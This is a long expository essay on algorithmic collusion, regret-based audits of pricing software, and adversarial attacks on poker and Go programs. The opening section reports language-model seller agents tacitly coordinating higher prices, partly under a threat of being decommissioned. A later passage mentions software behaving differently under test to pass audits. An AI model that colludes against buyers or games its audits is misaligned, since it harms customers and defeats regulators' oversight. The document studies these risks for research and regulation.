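In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had language models play both buyers and sellers. In a double auction, buyers name the most they will pay and sellers name the least they will accept. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, every trader could trade one lot at the midpoint between the matched bid and ask.

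The agents in the main tests were copies of GPT-4.1. In some sessions, sellers could message each other. In others, a regulator threatened to revoke the licences of sellers that colluded, or a chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep up their margins. The last column below is a rough estimate from the average price and total profit.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
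|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and regulator | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages and both pressures | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Agrawal and colleagues report more coordination when sellers could talk. The sellers mentioned coordination more often in their reasoning, and their asking prices became higher and more alike. But they earned less on average, apparently because their high prices lost them so many trades. They would have made $1,500 if all ten agents had traded at $90 in every round. The price difference is also uncertain, because with ten sessions of each kind, a gap of $2.81 would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

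Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. The average price therefore mostly shows how the two sides divided the gains, and the missing trades are better evidence of harm. The executive's message may have caused many of those missing trades, because it told sellers that management was scoring the average price of their completed trades, and a seller could score well on that measure while making very few.

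The regulator's warning lowered prices when given alone, but had almost no effect when the executive also applied pressure. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a newer one might detect sooner that it was losing sales.

### Trading on private information

Traders in financial markets can also gain by holding back. The standard model for studying this is one Albert Kyle published in 1985. In it, some traders know what an asset is worth, while others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and uses it to set the price. Heavy buying suggests that informed traders have good news, so the market maker raises the price. Informed traders who buy too eagerly therefore give away what they know.

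Suppose two informed traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its usual price, and that each share ordered raises the price by 1 cent. Leaving noise traders aside for the moment, the possible outcomes are:

| | Shares each trader orders | Rise in price | Profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 |
| One cheats | 450 and 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

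As in a pricing game, both traders gain if they both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Holding back also leaves the price $6 below the true value instead of $4, so other people learn less from the price.

Here, neither trader sees the other's order. If one cheats, the price rises by an extra $1.50. When noise traders usually move the price by less than 50 cents, the other trader can tell that something is wrong once the share's true value becomes public, but not when they often move it by $6.

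### Two routes to collusive profits

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. In each period, the programs traded a new asset whose value they both knew. They could remember the previous asset's price and true value, but not each other's orders.

The model also includes investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. When these investors are common, the market maker mainly tries to balance buying and selling. When they are rare, it mainly tries to estimate the asset's true value, so informed traders have to hide their trades among uninformed ones. Prices then reveal little about how much each informed trader is trading.

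With little noise and many of these investors, two programs reached a collusion index of about 0.75. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel gains little in this market (12.5% in the example above).

These programs had learned something close to Green and Porter's price wars. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next period and both lost money. An unexpected price movement caused by noise traders had the same effect if it was large enough, while a very small one caused no reaction. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the collusion index dropped to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs' reactions to past prices kept profits high.

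The programs learn to punish each other without being taught to. Early in training, each program estimates that large orders earn the most, because its rival is trading at random. Once both place large orders, their profits fall, and so do their estimates of what those orders earn. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders earn more after a moderate price movement. Small orders cause another moderate movement, so the programs keep placing them. After a sharp movement, they still estimate that large orders earn the most, and placing them works as a punishment even though neither program represents the possibility that the other cheated.

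With more noise, or with few investors who ignored news, the punishments disappeared but the high profits did not. Dou and colleagues trace these profits to a learning bias they call "artificial stupidity". It arises because a program stops using an order size after a bad result but keeps one after a good result.

Suppose in the earlier example that noise traders add or remove 600 shares with equal probability, and the rival orders 400:

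| Order | Profit if noise traders sell 600 | Profit if noise traders buy 600 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares | $4,000 | −$800 | $1,600 |
| 300 shares | $3,300 | −$300 | $1,500 |

The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. After a run of bad luck, the program rates it too low and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays wrong. If good luck makes the rating too high, the program keeps using the order and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, programs wrongly abandon large orders more often than small ones. Each program makes this mistake separately, but both benefit when the other places smaller orders.

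The two routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Punishment after price movements | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | High noise, or few investors who ignore news |
| Rival's reaction to a forced large order | Trades aggressively in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise on collusive profits | Lowers them | Raises them |
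| Effect of more patient traders | Raises them | Little or none |

Stigler was therefore right that punishment fails when noise hides cheating. But noise doesn't guarantee competition among programs that learn by trial and error. As Dou and colleagues increased the noise, the collusion index fell and then rose.

Collusion by punishment is also partly self-limiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues pointed out that the programs need informative prices to monitor each other, but their restrained trading makes prices less informative.

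### Is anyone enforcing it?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown, a trader, author and one of the Liar's Poker experts recruited to play Solly, objected to calling either outcome collusion. He asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection is fair for the ordinary and legal meanings of "collusion", but under Harrington's definition, which depends on reward and punishment, only the first route is collusion. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias might not count under Calvano and colleagues' definition either, but they include it because it harms other traders in much the same way.

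Later evidence fits the learning-bias explanation better than the punishment explanation. When Tran and Yu applied their forced-cheating test to Q-learning programs in a version of Kyle's market, the rival didn't react and cheating was profitable. With very little noise, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. Letting the programs learn from orders they hadn't placed removed the bias, just as the same kind of learning made bidders competitive in first-price auctions.

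This doesn't refute the first route, because the market Tran and Yu describe has no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues' own theory predicts that punishment can't work in such a market. An independent test would have to include investors who ignore news. It should also look for cheating plans that last several periods, like those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found against pricing programs.

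Trading programs also might not learn these punishments in practice. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade per second is about eight months to 1,600 years. They reply that trading firms train their programs in simulated markets, but pricing programs mostly stopped cooperating when they met rivals that had trained elsewhere.

Traders can profit from the learning bias without a shared history, as long as their rivals make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 review, warns that agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may share errors. But these profits are vulnerable to a trader that learns better. In the example with two informed traders, one that worked out the average profit from each order size could raise its order from 300 shares to 450 and earn $225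 more per period, and a rival with the learning bias would not respond.

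## Does the learning rule behind poker AI rule out collusion?

Pluribus learned poker by minimising regret, which involves comparing what it earned with what its alternatives would have earned. Several of the pricing and bidding programs that ended up competing rather than colluding had also learned what their alternatives would have earned. Some theorists have therefore proposed low regret as a legal test for pricing software. Prices approach the competitive level if every seller passes a strict version of this test, but they can stay high without any threats if only one seller does. Poker programs minimise a weaker kind of regret, and a test based on it wouldn't rule out collusion even if every seller passed.

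### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a shop can charge $8 or $10, and its records for ten days look like this:

| | Price charged | Daily profit at $8 | Daily profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | $10 | $50 | $40 |
| Days 6–10 | $8 | $60 | $65 |

The shop earned $500. It would have earned $550 by always charging $8 and $525 by always charging $10. Its *ordinary regret*, measured against the better of these, is $50 in total or $5 a day:

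regret = (1/T) × [most that one fixed price would have earned over T rounds − actual profit].

*Swap regret* allows a separate correction for each price the seller used. Here the best corrections are to charge $8 whenever the shop charged $10, and $10 whenever it charged $8. They would have earned $575, so swap regret is $7.50 a day:

swap regret = (1/T) × max over σ of the sum of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)] over all rounds.

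In each round, p is the price the seller charged and u gives the profit from any price. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price.

A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other players do. One example is exponential weights, which is more likely to choose an action the more that action would have earned so far. A formula in Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) implies that a seller choosing among 15 prices can keep its average regret after 10,000 rounds below about 3.3% of the largest possible profit.

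With two prices, the difference between the two kinds of regret hardly matters. The shop's total swap regret of $75 is the $50 it would have gained by always charging $8 plus the $25 it would have gained by always charging $10. If neither fixed price would have earned more, swap regret is zero too, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019).

With more options, ordinary regret can miss blatant collusion. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example with two bidders who each value an item at 1. In a first-price auction they should both bid close to 1. Instead they follow a shared schedule, both bidding 0 in a quarter of auctions, 0.46 in another quarter, 0.64 in another and 0.73 in the rest. Ties go to either bidder with equal probability. One bidder's options are:

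| Strategy | Auctions won | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the schedule | 50% | 0.271 |
| Always bid just above 0 | 25% | 0.250 |
| Always bid just above 0.46 | 50% | 0.270 |
| Always bid just above 0.64 | 75% | 0.270 |
| Always bid just above 0.73 | 100% | 0.270 |

Neither bidder could earn more with a fixed bid than by following the schedule, so neither has any ordinary regret, although the auctioneer receives only 0.46 on average. Both do have swap regret, because either one could win every auction and double its profit by slightly raising each of its bids.

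A program can follow this schedule and still be a no-regret algorithm, as long as it switches to ordinary regret-minimising learning if the other bidder deviates. That switch would push bids up, so it acts as a threat against deviating.

Common no-regret algorithms contain no such schedule. Many are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose past results are clearly worse than another's. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two mean-based sellers of identical products end up charging competitive prices.

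### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require pricing programs to have low swap regret. The proposed audit uses records from the real market instead of the program's code or a simulation. Regulators can learn little from a neural network's code, and a program might behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

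The audit detects tacit collusion because regret is calculated as if rivals would not have reacted to a different price. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that keeps to the monopoly price has a regret of about 0.154 in every period. This is the extra profit from undercutting once, and it counts as regret even if the cut would have started a price war that made it not worthwhile.

Hartline and colleagues chose swap regret because sellers may have private information. In their example, converted to dollars, one seller always charges $66. Its rival has a cost of $10 and can recognise customers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66. By my calculation from their demand model, the rival earns $17.80 per visitor, while the best single price would earn $17.73, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned $19.11 by charging $60 whenever it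 charged $66, so it has swap regret.

For each round, the seller has to record:

- the probability with which its program chose each possible price;
- the price it actually charged;
- how much it sold.

The regulator also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs. It doesn't need the program's code or any records from rivals.

The records don't show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the audit estimates this from the program's random choices. If the program had a 10% chance of charging $60 and made one sale at that price, the audit counts ten sales at $60 for that round. It counts none in rounds when the program charged something else. The estimates for individual rounds are badly wrong, but the errors average out. The audit then assumes the seller has whatever cost makes it look best, adds a margin for error and checks whether the resulting regret is low enough.

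With enough data, a seller will very probably pass if its regret is below the target and fail if its regret is at least twice the target. If all sellers have vanishing swap regret, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium* of the one-round game, in which each price is a best response given the information that led the seller to choose it. Threats can't support high prices in this equilibrium, because a one-round game has no later round in which to carry them out.

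The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the program tries each at least 0.5% of the time, and the regulator tolerates regret of up to 10% of the highest price. By Hartline and colleagues' formula, 95% confidence then requires about 6.7 billion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and less data might be enough in practice, but a seller that changes its price once an hour would never get near that many rounds.

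Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove the requirement that a seller try every price, since a shop may have good reasons to charge $2.99 and never $3.00. They assume the worst about prices the seller never tried, and the seller passes the new audit if its regret would be low even then. They also construct a market where two sellers without private information both have vanishing ordinary regret but charge more than competitive prices much of the time. One seller steers the other, which uses a mean-based algorithm. This example strengthens the case for testing swap regret.

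A seller can still pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues audited simulated Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers failed if the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely and passed if it allowed for a wide enough range of costs. The regulator would therefore have to investigate costs as well as prices.

A limit on swap regret also raises a legal difficulty, because it comes close to ordering a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer asked how a court could issue such an order. The limit is easier to impose on a program than on a manager, since the firm can install an algorithm that satisfies it, but it would still forbid a kind of foresight that the law now allows.

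### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market in which only one of two sellers, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. Customers always buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The other seller draws a random price from the same distribution every round, whatever the learner does, so it can't threaten the learner.

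Suppose first that the rival is equally likely to charge any price from 0 to 1:

1. The learner faces the same odds every round. To avoid regret, it must charge the best price against those odds in almost every round.
2. A price of p undercuts the rival with probability 1 − p, so it earns p × (1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25.
3. The rival makes the sale when its own price is below 0.50. This happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125.
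4. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

The rival can do better by charging high prices more often. Suppose its chance of charging more than p is 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 up to 1, so that it charges the maximum 37% of the time. The learner then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 from any price in that range. With a slight adjustment, the rival can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The rival then undercuts that price 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37, so customers pay 0.74 on average.

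This is close to the best distributions that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for up to 200 price levels. Each seller earns 37% of the monopoly profit, compared with 50% if they split the monopoly profit evenly, and the collusion index is about 0.74. The figures they prove for every no-regret algorithm are much smaller. When a rival prices uniformly at random, the guaranteed profit is only about 1% of the monopoly profit.

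The learner always shares in the gains. If the rival earns an average of c per round, the rival must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could therefore have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, and a no-regret algorithm must do about as well.

If the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the two programs are in equilibrium at high prices, so neither seller has a reason to change programs. The learner is already making its best response to the rival's fixed odds, and a result by Deng and colleagues, described below, implies that the rival can't do noticeably better with any other program. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove similar results for a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, if customers are sensitive enough to price.

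### Is the rival behaving reasonably?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their example involves neither threats nor a failure to maximise profit, and that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to change.

Hartline and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that the rival would fail their audit. It would fail badly, because it earns 0.37 per round and could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner did. The rival doesn't do this because the learner would soon respond by undercutting it, but the regret calculation leaves out such reactions.

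The learner's reaction partly enforces high prices, although nobody designed it as a punishment. If the rival made a lasting price cut, the learner would learn to charge less, so the rival gains by keeping its prices high. A single cut would hardly affect the learner, because its choices depend on a long history. The usual test for punishment, which forces a price cut for one period, would therefore detect no punishment.

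It is less clear whether a regulator should object. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, told Quanta Magazine that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. Hartline told the magazine he would ban every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property. But he doesn't consider the example collusion, because collusion requires two parties and the learner is doing nothing wrong.

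In his 2026 review, Hartline concedes that nobody can distinguish a shrewd seller that leads prices upwards from an ignorant one that charges too much. He proposes regulating whether each seller competes, which the audit can measure, rather than whether it colludes. The rule is workable, but it would make some honest mistakes illegal. He thinks that is acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain.

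### Steering a learner

The rival in the pricing example raises the learner's profit as well as its own. In other games, a player who understands how a learner works can take nearly everything from it.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer with a mean-based algorithm. The paper cites evidence that advertisers on Bing bid much as no-regret learners would, so the question has practical relevance. In its example, scaled here to dollars and 600 rounds, the item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter, at random. The best fixed price earns the seller $25 a round, or $15,000 in total.

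Instead, the seller lets the buyer bid either $0, which wins nothing, or $100, which wins the item. The winner pays nothing for the first 300 rounds and $100 after that. For each value, the buyer keeps a separate running total of how well a bid of $100 would have done so far, and makes that bid as long as the total is positive.

| Item's value to the buyer | Gain per round while free | Gain per round at $100 | Last round in which it buys |
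|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | −$75 | 400 |
| $50 | $50 | −$50 | 600 |
| $100 | $100 | $0 | 600 |

When the item is worth $25, the free rounds build up a total of $7,500, which takes 100 expensive rounds to use up. When it is worth $50, the total lasts until the end. The seller therefore sells in each of rounds 301 to 400, for $10,000, and in about half of the last 200 rounds, for another $10,000. Its $20,000 revenue is a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

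All 600 items together are worth $30,000 to the buyer. Braverman and colleagues prove that, over enough rounds, the seller can get arbitrarily close to that amount by offering more possible bids and choosing when each one turns from cheap to expensive. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

The scheme requires a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth. If the buyer never bids that high, the seller can still earn $17,500 in the example by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later.

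The buyer does no worse than if it had never bid, so it has no ordinary regret. Its mistake is to keep buying items worth $50 after learning to refuse those worth $25. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that also does no worse than if it had acted as though the item were worth less. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can earn no more than by charging the best fixed price.

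Deng and colleagues work out more generally which learners are protected. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player respond as well as possible. Against any no-regret learner, a player can earn about that much. It can't earn noticeably more if any of these conditions holds:

- the players' payoffs always add up to the same total;
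- the learner has no swap regret;
- the learner has only two possible actions.

Outside these cases, a mean-based learner may be vulnerable. In one game where the learner has three actions, the Stackelberg value is 0, but an opponent who switches strategy halfway through earns an average of about 1 per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. For any learner without it, an opponent can earn significantly more than the Stackelberg value in some game.

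Ordinary regret is a good target in two-player poker because the game meets the first condition, but a pricing game doesn't meet it. Even a seller with no swap regret is only guaranteed to lose no more than it would to a rival that openly committed to a strategy, and its customers get no protection. In the pricing example, the rival earns its Stackelberg value of 0.37.

### Misleading your own bidding agent

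Learning agents also give their owners a new way to cheat. Kolumbus and Nisan study owners who tell a regret-minimising agent what an item is worth and let it bid in a long series of auctions. In an ordinary second-price auction, bidding your true value is always at least as good as any other bid, but an owner can still do better by telling the agent a false value.

Suppose the item is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other, and both agents use exponential weights. The stronger agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. The weaker agent then loses the auction no matter what it bids, so it doesn't learn to prefer 0.5 to 0.1, and its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5. The stronger agent pays about 0.27 on average, instead of 0.5.

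A user who values the item at 0.4 can take advantage of this by overstating his value to his agent. If he tells the truth, his agent will lose to an agent whose user values the item at 0.5. If he claims a value of 1, his agent will win almost every auction at an average price of 0.27, and he will gain about 0.13 each time.

If bidding settles down in first-price auctions between mean-based agents, the winner pays about the second-highest value, so users gain nothing by lying to their agents about their values. This reverses the ranking that Banchio and Skrzypacz found for Q-learning bidders, who bid competitively in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones. An auctioneer therefore can't choose the safer format without knowing how the bidders learn.

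Users who lie to their agents can also end up with something close to collusion. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction in which two users with equal values competed for two advertising slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other. The auctioneer got 31% of the total value when both users told their agents the truth, compared with 33% in equilibrium. When each user chose the most profitable report given the other's, one exaggerated its value as much as possible, the other understated its value, and the auctioneer's share fell to 11%.

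Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) calls users' choice of what to report to their agents a "meta-game" and finds that users generally have an incentive to misreport. An audit of the agents alone could miss the misreporting, since each agent may be faithfully minimising regret for the value it was given.

### A program that has stopped learning

These theorems describe algorithms that keep learning while they play. Pluribus stopped learning before its matches, and in training it had minimised regret only against copies of itself. A pricing program trained the same way could fail an audit in a real market just because its rivals behaved differently from those copies.

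The trick with the free items also fails against a program that has stopped learning, because early gifts can't change what it does later. An opponent can still exploit any weaknesses already in its strategy, but can't create new ones by manipulating its experience. In the pricing example, such a program could only be the rival with fixed odds. Whether it kept prices high would depend on the prices it had learned in training, and mean-based self-play with identical products leads to low ones.

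Hartline notes a 2025 result that a learner needs a stronger property than no swap regret to be safe from steering in games with private information or sequences of moves. Poker and many auctions have both features. CFR guarantees only low ordinary regret, so a firm that kept learning with it in a live market would have no general protection against a rival that understood the algorithm.

Firms may also fall between the two cases by freezing a pricing program for a month and then retraining it on the latest sales. Such a program learns slowly over many months, so a patient rival might be able to influence how later versions set prices, even though each version doesn't learn while it is in use.

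## Can strong agents exploit others, and can they be exploited themselves?

A program that has stopped learning can win money from weaker players, but a patient opponent may also find a way to win money from it. Researchers can test this in games by freezing a program and training an attacker against it. Such attackers have beaten several programs that outplay the best human players. Few markets give an attacker such a good opportunity, but some come close.

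### Winning without looking for weaknesses

Pluribus doesn't study its opponents, yet it profits from their mistakes. *Student of Games* (2021) describes equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game as perfect defence, which can still win when the opponent errs.

An equilibrium strategy doesn't profit from every mistake, though. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, Feather, which lost to the other three. Ann plays the equilibrium strategy, so she never picks Feather and picks the others with equal probability. If Ben always plays Rock, he breaks even against her on average, although anyone could predict his next move. If he plays Feather one time in ten, he loses an average of a tenth of a point per round, which Ann gains without needing to notice what he is doing.

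Poker has many options that lose money on average, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, so equilibrium play wins steadily against careless opponents. To profit from a habit like always playing Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player has to depart from equilibrium and give up some protection against being exploited.

### How to exploit an opponent safely

Suppose Ann and Ben play ordinary rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. Ben plays Rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. Ann's average result depends on how far she leans towards Paper, and on whether Ben changes his play in response:

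| Ann's strategy | If Ben keeps his habit | If Ben finds his best response |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| Paper 53%, Rock 33%, Scissors 13% | +$0.10 | −$0.20 |
| Always Paper | +$0.25 | −$1.00 |

McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy *ε-safe* if its average result can't fall more than ε below what equilibrium play guarantees. Among strategies with an ε of 20 cents, the one in the middle row earns the most from Ben's habit. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an equivalent method, in which Ann assumes that Ben follows his habit with some probability and otherwise does whatever hurts her most.

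Ben might also be faking his habit. If Ann always plays Paper, 40 rounds of leaning towards Rock cost him $10. He can then switch to Scissors and be ahead after 11 more rounds, unless Ann notices sooner. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to this kind of deception and to mistakes in modelling the opponent.

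McCracken and Bowling address this by letting ε change with the results. Ann gets a small allowance for risk each round, which grows when she does better than equilibrium play guarantees and shrinks when she does worse. If the allowance is $1 in the first round, 50 cents in the second, 33 cents in the third and so on, it adds up to about $7.50 over 1,000 rounds, or less than a cent per round on average. But Jeary and Turrini point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) that the method is provably safe only if the game goes on forever.

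Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking a worse result than equilibrium play guarantees. In 2015 they proved themselves wrong. As Jeary and Turrini describe their solution, a player can safely risk whatever the opponent has already given away through *gifts*, which are mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so safe exploitation is impossible there. With Feather in the game, it works like this:

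1. Ann plays her equilibrium strategy until Ben plays Feather. This mistake is worth $1 to her, so she now has $1 to risk.
2. She plays Paper for certain, which could lose her at most $1.
3. If Ben plays Scissors, her balance is back to zero and she returns to equilibrium play. If he plays Rock, her balance rises to $2 and she can play Paper again.

Lucky wins don't add to the balance Ann can risk. If her equal mix happens to beat Ben's Rock five times in a row, she still has nothing to risk. If lucky wins counted, she would take extra risks after good luck with nothing to offset them after bad luck, and a clever opponent could make her lose on average.

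This is much harder in real poker. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for no-limit hold'em. It also requires either seeing the opponent's cards or making worst-case assumptions about them, and players don't show the cards they fold. Jeary and Turrini drop the requirement for an exact equilibrium. They guarantee only that the program will do no worse than its ordinary strategy could do against its worst possible opponent. They tested this on simplified poker, and the guarantee would be very weak for some full-size programs.

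*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) takes a more direct approach. Its agent proposes a new strategy based on the opponent's observed play, then calculates exactly how much a best response could win against that strategy. This amount determines how far the agent may use the strategy. The exact calculation is possible only in games small enough to solve.

The same work lists several programs that train in advance against a population of opponents, so that during play they only have to recognise which kind they face. This could overcome Brown and Sandholm's objection that learning an opponent's habits takes too many hands. About 30 observed bets are usually enough to tell a player who bluffs one time in ten from one who bluffs four times in ten. Learning from scratch how a player behaves in every situation would take far more.

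A firm can't rely on these guarantees, because a market has no fixed total payoff. In Lee's four-seller market, each seller earns 0.0815 per period under competitive pricing. But if the other three price at or below cost, the fourth can earn at most about 0.027 under the demand formula. Its guaranteed profit is therefore at most about a third of the competitive level, so a strategy that is "safe" by this standard could still do very badly.

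### Strong poker programs with large weaknesses

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) measured how much an attacker could win from leading programs at two-player no-limit hold'em. The attacker can query how the program would play any of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and it uses the results to work out which cards the program probably holds.

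Suppose a program has a strong hand 20% of the time. It always bets a strong hand and bets a weak one a quarter of the time. When it bets, its hand is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the pot is now $300 and a call costs $100, an attacker whose cards beat only the weak hands earns an average of

0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100

by calling. The attacker makes such a calculation for each action it considers, assuming that nobody will bet again. This is a crude plan, so its winnings show only the minimum that a perfect attacker could earn. The table gives them in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

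| Program | Attacker may only call or fold | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

A player who folded every hand would lose only 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in that year's computer poker championship, where the top three programs beat one another by fewer than 24 thousandths per hand. Slumbot had won its match against Act1, but the attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Results between good programs are evidently a poor guide to how either would do against an attacker.

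Most of the weakness came from grouping similar cards, which kept the programs from distinguishing hands that the attacker could tell apart. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every combination of cards, but it could still be exploited because it considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An opponent limited to the same actions could win only 90 thousandths per hand from it, while an attacker that used other bet sizes won 2,403.

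Pluribus should be less vulnerable to both tricks, because its search during play uses exact cards for the current round and can respond to unusual bets. But a match against professionals can't measure how much a trained attacker would win from it, because the professionals saw only its bets and the cards it showed, and each had at most a few thousand hands to find a flaw.

### A trained attacker against Solly

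Dewey and colleagues tested their Liar's Poker program, Solly, by training attackers against it. In the three-player game, each attacker played against two copies of Solly that no longer learned. The attacker was a simple neural network that estimated the value of each possible bid or challenge. It trained for a million steps, whereas Solly had played billions of hands.

The attackers earned about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly from early in its training, and about 0.25 against the more advanced versions. The maximum is 2 units per round, which requires winning every round with a successful bid. Solly had become much harder to exploit, but it still lost to small programs with far less training.

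The attackers did about equally well in each of the three seats, and a network four times as large did no better. A different kind of attacker might still do better, so 0.25 is a minimum.

In the two-player game, the attacker won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Human experts had won 4 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 10. The experts' result is too noisy to show whether they found any of the same weaknesses.

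### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known attack of this kind was on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. The game has no hidden information, so bluffing doesn't complicate it.

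The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's neural network, rather than with its own as in ordinary self-play. Training began against older, weaker versions of KataGo, because an attacker that lost every game early on would have had little to learn from.

The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It wins mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

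The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the best human players. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Human experts can also learn the attacker's method and use it without a computer.

The ring attack exploits a weakness that many programs share. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Golaxy and FineArt, which different teams built. An attacker therefore doesn't always need access to the program it wants to beat, since practising on a similar one may be enough.

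Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each time, they let new attackers train against the improved program:

| Defence | What new attackers achieved |
|---|---|
| Add examples of the ring trap to KataGo's training | One attacker found a different trick and won 91% of games; another used a larger ring and won 56%, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move |
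| Alternate nine rounds of attack and defence | One attacker won 81% of games with under 5% of the defender's training compute |
| Use a different type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

The defended programs almost always beat the attacks they had trained against. But their defence did not carry over to rings of a different size, or with a different group of stones inside, which a person would see as the same trick. The defences did have some value, because new attacks took more computing power to find, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work. The 81% attacker also did worse when the defender searched further ahead.

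Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely sees positions that a copy would avoid, so it may never learn to judge them correctly. The language-model sellers' training had a similar gap, because a seller's copy cheated too rarely for the seller to learn how to respond.

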